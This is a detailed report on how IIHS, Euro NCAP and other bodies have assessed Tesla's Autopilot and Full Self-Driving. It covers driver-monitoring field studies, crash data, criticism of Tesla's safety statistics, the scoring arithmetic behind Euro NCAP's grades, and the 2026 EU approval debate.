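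Tesla has since done well in other official tests, but a car can pass these and still have the weaknesses that IIHS found in 2024. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) announced that the 2026–27 Model Y had earned the institute's highest award. The criteria cover crash protection, headlights and the prevention of collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, but not partial automation safeguards. NHTSA also announced that the 2026 Model Y had passed new tests of driver assistance, but these covered features such as automatic emergency braking for pedestrians.

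### How drivers learn the reminders

The ratings cover when a car sends an alert, but not how real drivers respond. To study that, IIHS worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab on a field study of Autopilot. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent 2020 Model 3s to 14 people for a month each (*Finding windows of opportunity*, 2024). None had used partial automation before. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Cameras recorded the drivers' faces and hands, and the road.

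The drivers covered 12,161 miles (19,570 km) with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They ended 98% of these at the first stage, a silent message on the screen, usually by nudging the wheel. Another 72 escalated to louder, more urgent alerts. Sixteen of those ended with the car slowing down and locking the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16.

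Over the month, the drivers got better at avoiding the escalations but not at paying attention.

| Change around Autopilot's reminders | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |

First-stage reminders rose by 26% and escalations fell by 64%, although there were so few escalations that the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the share they spent on things unrelated to driving rose by nine points. Drivers also took their hands off again sooner after a reminder stopped.

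In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Harkey said that people learn what the system trains them to do, so they nudge the wheel if a nudge counts as attention. The results support IIHS's demand that cars monitor drivers' eyes as well as their hands. They also show a drawback of relying on steering force alone, since about half of the first-stage reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel.

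Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier and quicker escalation of the reminders might leave less time for distraction, but say that this needs testing. They looked only at the seconds around each alert, not at whole trips, and could not say whether the changes made a crash more or less likely. Autopilot monitored these drivers only through the steering wheel, so people whose Teslas also use the cabin camera may behave differently.

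Lockouts may be fairly common. In an earlier IIHS survey, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, around 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart, though some had confused a brief interruption with a lockout. Distraction also occurs with other makes. In a companion study of 29 people driving a Volvo S90, every group ate, groomed or used electronics more often with the assistance on than without it.

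### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

More distraction would matter less if the automation prevented enough crashes to offset it. The best evidence from IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) comes from two studies of the same Nissan and BMW vehicles, one using insurance claims and the other police reports (IIHS, 2024).

HLDI compared claim rates for cars with different sets of features. Nissan Rogues from 2017–19 with forward collision warning and AEB had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding ACC or ProPILOT Assist, which includes lane centering, brought no further reduction. Among BMW and Mini cars from 2013–17, those with only warning and braking had 13% fewer such claims, while those that also had ACC had 25% fewer. Adding BMW's partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

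Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps that lane centering could not prevent, which could hide a benefit on highways. Jessica Cicchino, who leads research at IIHS, therefore turned to police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, and counted only the kinds that partial automation might prevent. The initial results favored Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Rogues with the system ran into the vehicle in front 62% less often than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while those with only forward collision warning, AEB and ACC did so 54% less often.

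But the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to switch on ProPILOT Assist, whose lane centering works only behind another vehicle below 37 mph (60 km/h). The differences were greatest in the dark, probably because, as Cicchino found, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. For the BMWs, she found no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

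Neither study could determine whether the system was on in a crash. The cars were five to 11 years old and none was a Tesla, and a newer system may do better. The studies do not prove that Autopilot fails to prevent crashes, but they show that a difference in equipment can easily look like a benefit of automation, even between cars of the same model.

### Tesla's figures

According to Tesla's 2024 figures, a car on Autopilot was about 10 times safer than the US average and five times safer than a Tesla with the technology off. By those figures, a Tesla without Autopilot is already twice as safe as the average car, so some of the tenfold difference must come from something else. The comparison between Teslas is fairer, but carmakers design partial automation mainly for controlled-access highways, which have the lowest fatal crash rates of any roads.

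In May 2026, Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method behind Tesla's newer claims for FSD. Ten called it misleading marketing, Carrier Management (2026) reported. The main problem is that Tesla counts crashes of its own cars that are serious enough to set off an airbag, and compares them with a national rate that includes much milder crashes. Suppose two identical fleets each have three crashes per million miles, one of which sets off an airbag. Comparing the first fleet's airbag crashes with all of the second fleet's crashes would make the first look three times safer.

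Electrek put the exaggeration that Reuters found at a factor of three. If that applies in full to Tesla's claim that FSD is seven times safer than the average driver, the advantage shrinks to a little over two times. That figure still doesn't account for the age of the cars. Teslas average 4.1 years old and US vehicles as a whole 12.8, according to the Reuters text republished by MEXC, and newer cars of most makes have more features that prevent crashes. Cicchino could not separate the effect of automation from that of headlights even among Rogues built within a few years of each other, and Tesla's comparison leaves far bigger differences between cars uncorrected.

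Tesla also gave such figures to European regulators. Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that Tesla claimed on one slide that cars using FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average US driver. In the same presentation, Tesla claimed that FSD could save 32,000 lives. Researchers objected that the latter figure assumes FSD Teslas replace every vehicle on US roads, including lorries and motorcycles.

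It is unclear whether the figures influenced any approval. The Dutch vehicle authority, which approved FSD in April 2026, said it tests the system itself and does not rely on marketing claims or outside statistics, according to 新浪科技's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report. Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, said Tesla should give its raw data to a university for qualified researchers to check. Tesla did not respond to Reuters.

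In June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. They also wanted stricter reporting rules, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter.

Federal crash reports in their present form cannot settle the matter. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in NHTSA filings that listed Autopilot or FSD as on, but redactions limit what the public can learn. A crash count also cannot be converted to a rate without the miles driven, and it does not show how many crashes the systems prevented.

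## Euro NCAP's gradings of Autopilot in 2020 and 2025

Euro NCAP scores both driving ability and driver engagement, and counts only the lower score. IIHS left driving ability out of its ratings, and Consumer Reports let good steering partly make up for poor driver engagement. Euro NCAP has applied its method to Autopilot twice, in a Model 3 in October 2020 and a Model S in June 2025. Both cars received a "Moderate" grade, even though Autopilot earned more than 90 points out of 100 for its driving each time.

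### How Euro NCAP calculates the grade

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway Assist Systems Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020) sets a maximum of 100 points for each of the three scores: Vehicle Assistance for driving ability, Driver Engagement, and Safety Backup for emergencies. Two steps turn these scores into a total:

Assistance Competence = the lower of Driver Engagement and Vehicle Assistance

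Total = Assistance Competence + Safety Backup (maximum 200)

| Total | Grade |
|---|---|
| 160 or more | Very Good |
| 140 to under 160 | Good |
| 120 to under 140 | Moderate |
| 100 to under 120 | Entry |
| Under 100 | Not Recommended |

Euro NCAP counts the lower score because it believes that the more a car assists, the more it must keep the driver engaged. *Assisted Driving Gradings Explained* adds that a good result in one area does not help without a good result in the other. The rule also limits simple systems. In 2020 the Renault Clio and Peugeot 2008 earned only "Entry" because they offered modest assistance, although Euro NCAP thought this kept their drivers involved.

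### The Model 3 in 2020

Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model 3 Autopilot* (2020) reports that the Model 3, running software version 2020.36.10, earned 91.7 points for Vehicle Assistance. It stayed in the centre of its lane through an S-bend at 80, 100 and 120 km/h (50, 62 and 75 mph). Its ACC earned all 40 points and needed AEB only in the most critical tests, when another car cut into or swerved out of the lane. The car lost points only for speed assistance, for example because it did not respond to variable or temporary speed limits on highways.

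The full marks for adaptive cruise control (ACC) included ten points for how the car restarts after stopping in traffic. Euro NCAP accepts an automatic restart if the car's sensors check that the way is clear. IIHS later rated Autopilot "poor" for restarting by itself, because its own test requires the driver to be involved.

The car scored another 95 points for Safety Backup. When its camera or radar was covered, it warned the driver and would not run Autopilot. It avoided the collisions in the test, and when the driver stopped responding, it came to a controlled stop in its lane.

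The Driver Engagement score was much lower:

10 (consumer information) + 16.5 (system status) + 10 (driver monitoring) + 0 (cooperative steering) = 36.5

Consumer information covers what buyers learn before they drive. A system name earns ten points if it contains "assist" or a variant, five if it is neutral, and none if it contains a word such as "auto" or "pilot", both of which appear in "Autopilot". Euro NCAP also objected to Tesla's promotional material, but found that the handbook described the system's limits correctly.

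The car displayed Autopilot's status clearly, but it had no head-up display to put it in the driver's line of sight. For driver monitoring, the car earned ten points by meeting a United Nations regulation on steering systems. The regulation requires a visual warning within 15 seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel, an audible one within 30 seconds, and a shutdown within a further 30 seconds. Euro NCAP offered another 15 points for direct monitoring, such as with a camera. The Model 3 had a cabin camera, but Tesla did not use it to monitor the driver.

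The total counts only the lower of the engagement and assistance scores (36.5 and 91.7), so it was 36.5 + 95 = 131.5 (calculated). Three cars in the round earned "Very Good", one earned "Good", and four, including the Model 3, earned "Moderate", so the Model 3 ranked between fifth and eighth out of ten. If Euro NCAP had averaged the engagement and assistance scores instead, the total would have been 159.1, less than a point short of "Very Good".

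### Why cooperative steering scored zero

Euro NCAP tests cooperative steering, which it calls driving collaboration, by imitating a driver who avoids a pothole. At 72 km/h (45 mph), the tester turns the wheel five degrees one way and then the other over four seconds. The tester does this three times with lane centering on and three times with it off, and compares the force needed. The car earns up to five points, depending on how much more force the tester needs with lane centering on, and none if the force at least doubles.

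Another 20 points depend on whether lane centering keeps assisting throughout the manoeuvre. A car gets all 20 if it does, 10 if the assistance stops but resumes by itself, and none if the driver has to switch it on again. Autopilot resisted the driver and then disengaged. Its overall score of zero implies that it also at least doubled the force.

A journalist tried a similar manoeuvre at the track of Thatcham Research, the British safety body that launched the gradings with Euro NCAP. *Euro NCAP’s New Assisted Driving Grading to reduce safety tech confusion* (Allan, 2020) reports that the BMW 3 Series let the driver steer round a cone at 50 mph (80 km/h) without resisting, and quickly resumed lane centering. The Model 3 took real effort to steer, and its system then shut off with a series of warnings. Matthew Avery, Thatcham's director of research, said Tesla's very capable system "actively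 discourages drivers from engaging". Euro NCAP called it "more authoritarian than cooperative", and IIHS also rated Autopilot "poor" for cooperative steering in 2024.

### The Model S in 2025

Nearly five years later, Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025) reported a similar pattern of scores.

| Score | Maximum | Model 3, 2020 | Model S, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer information | 25 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
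| System status | 25 | 16.5 | 14.9 |
| Driver monitoring | 25 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Cooperative steering | 25 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Driver Engagement (sum of the above) | 100 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| Vehicle Assistance | 100 | 91.7 | 96.1 |
| Safety Backup | 100 | 95.0 | 94.8 |
| Total (calculated) | 200 | 131.5 | 125.7 |

Euro NCAP published the main results without decimals, as 30% for Assistance Competence and 94% for Safety Backup.

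Nearly all of the fall in Autopilot's score came from driver monitoring, where the rules had become stricter, so the fall does not show that Autopilot had become worse at keeping drivers engaged. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Test & Assessment Protocol* (2024) gave only five points for the hands-off warnings that had earned ten in 2020, and only if the car also locked the driver out for the rest of the journey after at most three severe warnings. Another five points required a steering wheel that senses touch directly, not only the force of the driver's hands. The lock-out was not new in 2025, since Autopilot had already locked out drivers of 2020 Model 3s in the IIHS field study.

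The single point for cooperative steering also does not prove that the steering had become easier to override, because Euro NCAP had changed the pothole manoeuvre. The tester now steered to a set distance from the lane line instead of a set wheel angle. According to Euro NCAP's results page, assistance still stopped when the driver steered, although one line on the data sheet contradicts this. The grade thresholds and the rule about the lower score stayed the same.

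Autopilot's driving improved in some ways. The Model S responded to variable and temporary speed limits, though it began to slow for variable ones only after passing the sign. Its ACC no longer needed help from emergency braking in any test. In the car Euro NCAP tested, Autopilot still did not use the cabin camera to monitor the driver. According to Tesla's current instructions, the camera does check attention, so Autopilot might earn more points in a new test. Euro NCAP said it tested the latest software available for the Model S but did not give a version number.

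Other carmakers had shown that a car could assist well and still involve the driver. The Porsche Macan scored 85% for Assistance Competence and 92% for Safety Backup, earning a "Very Good" grading. According to Euro NCAP, its steering blended smoothly with the driver's own. Carscoops pointed out that the Kia EV3 and Renault 5, which cost much less than a Model S, scored 74% and 73% for Assistance Competence. Both were also graded "Very Good".

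The Volvo EX30 shared Tesla's "Moderate" grade, partly for a different reason. Euro NCAP judged it unsafe that the car did not lock out drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings to hold the wheel. Like the Tesla, the EX30 displayed alerts on a central touchscreen, away from the road.

### What would have raised Tesla's grade

Driver Engagement scored far below Vehicle Assistance in both years, so each additional engagement point would have raised the total by one point. The following totals are calculated from Euro NCAP's scores and rules.

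| Change to Autopilot | Model 3, 2020 | Model S, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131.5, Moderate | 125.7, Moderate |
| A name containing "assist" | 141.5, Good | 135.7, Moderate |
| Full marks for consumer information | 146.5, Good | 140.7, Good |
| Full marks for cooperative steering | 156.5, Good | 149.7, Good |
| Full marks for both | 171.5, Very Good | 164.7, Very Good |

In 2020, renaming Autopilot would have been enough to raise the Model 3's grade to "Good". In 2025, even full marks for consumer information would have left the Model S on the borderline of "Good", with a total of 139 based on Euro NCAP's rounded percentages. In both years, Tesla could have gained the most points from cooperative steering.

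A car can gain a grade without any change to its software. Euro NCAP justifies this by arguing that the information people receive before they use a system shapes how much assistance they expect from it.

### The dispute over the name

In 2016, Consumer Reports asked Tesla to drop the name "Autopilot". In 2020, Avery called the name and Tesla's descriptions misleading. When Euro NCAP announced the 2025 results, it accused Tesla of misleading consumers about the system's capabilities "simply through its name and marketing".

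When German authorities asked Tesla in October 2016 to stop using the name Autopilot, the company replied that the aerospace industry had long used the term for a system that works under a human pilot's direct supervision. That description of an aircraft autopilot is accurate, but airline pilots train to supervise one, and a car buyer may know the word only from films.

In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of IIHS surveyed about 2,000 American drivers on what they inferred from the names of five partial automation systems, without telling them the makes of car. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Six percent thought a nap would be acceptable with Autopilot on, about twice the share for the other systems.

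The survey supports Euro NCAP's claim that the name encourages people to expect too much. It is weaker evidence about owners, who can read the handbook and who see the car's warnings whenever they let go of the wheel. It also did not measure whether people who misunderstood the name drove differently.

Tesla did not rename Autopilot between the two gradings, even though it had lost ten points. It has since dropped the name from its California marketing under threat of a licence suspension, but still uses it in Europe.

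In October 2026, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving, a name that implied even more automation than Autopilot, to Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe while seeking EU approval for the system. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that Tesla also changed the system under pressure from France, Germany and other countries. It tightened driver monitoring and reduced how far the car could exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. On a road with a 100 km/h (62 mph) limit, that lowers the maximum speed from 150 to 110 km/h (93 to 68 mph).

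Under Euro NCAP's rules, the new name would probably earn all ten points, because it contains a variant of "assist".

### Approval of FSD in Europe

The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026, and other EU countries could then recognise the Dutch approval. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to one country's decision having such a wide effect. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it warned that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across the EU.

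By the end of June, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had recognised the approval, according to ETSC (2026), but the Danish motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in how the system behaved. By early December, nearly a dozen countries besides the Netherlands had approved FSD, most of them small.

*EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (The Star, 2026) reported that EU countries were due to vote on 15 December 2026, after the European Commission postponed an earlier meeting. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The population requirement makes France's vote important. France had said it would oppose the system, but its transport minister announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. France also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system once it is on French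 roads.

*Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed Tesla must make safety-related changes before the system can receive EU-wide approval. If EU countries vote against approval, the existing national approvals will become invalid.

Euro NCAP does not appear to have graded a Tesla since June 2025, or to have graded FSD at all. In *Tesla FSD has ‘a big danger’ according to Euro NCAP* (2026), published before the Dutch approval, a Euro NCAP representative said that if FSD came to Europe, testers would focus more on driver engagement than on how well the system drove. The current protocol covers highways and roads between towns but not city streets, so testers could not use it to judge all of FSD.

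### Why Teslas also earn five stars

Euro NCAP's star ratings mainly reflect how well a car protects people in a crash and how well it avoids one while a person is driving. Teslas do very well on both. The Model Y earned five stars in 2022, with 97% for protecting adults and 98% for Safety Assist, which covers features such as emergency braking, according to InsideEVs' *European Tesla Model Y Amazes In Euro NCAP Safety Tests*. Euro NCAP (2022) reported that the Model S also earned maximum points in that year's full-width crash test. In 2025 the Model 3 and Model Y were among Euro NCAP's best-in-class cars, while Autopilot in a Model S earned "Moderate".

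The Model Y earned full marks for camera-based driver monitoring in its 2022 star rating, but Euro NCAP gave Autopilot no credit for a camera in 2020 or 2025. The star rating assesses whether the car can recognise an inattentive or tired driver during ordinary driving, while the assisted driving grading also requires the camera to work as part of the assistance. Under the 2024 rules, for example, the driver must not be able to switch on the assistance while the camera is blocked, and the assistance must stop within ten seconds if the camera fails during a drive. techyes' *Tesla model y five star safety euro ncap* noted that neither Autopilot nor FSD was part of the star tests.

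The same distinction applies to the US driver assistance tests that the 2026 Model Y passed. NHTSA checked features, including blind-spot warnings, that help a person who is already driving. The car can have all of them without Autopilot or FSD. Electrek called NHTSA's announcement closer to a public relations win than a safety milestone and argued that the agency should focus on its open investigations of FSD.

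Euro NCAP overhauled its star rating in 2026 and has begun to link it to the assisted driving test. Under Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a car that offers assisted driving gets no points for driver monitoring in the star rating unless it scores at least 50% for each of cooperative steering and driver monitoring in the assisted driving test. The 2025 Model S scored 4% and 20% respectively (calculated). The 2026 test distributes the monitoring points differently, but a Tesla with the same steering would still get no driver monitoring points in the star rating, however well its camera recognised a tired driver.
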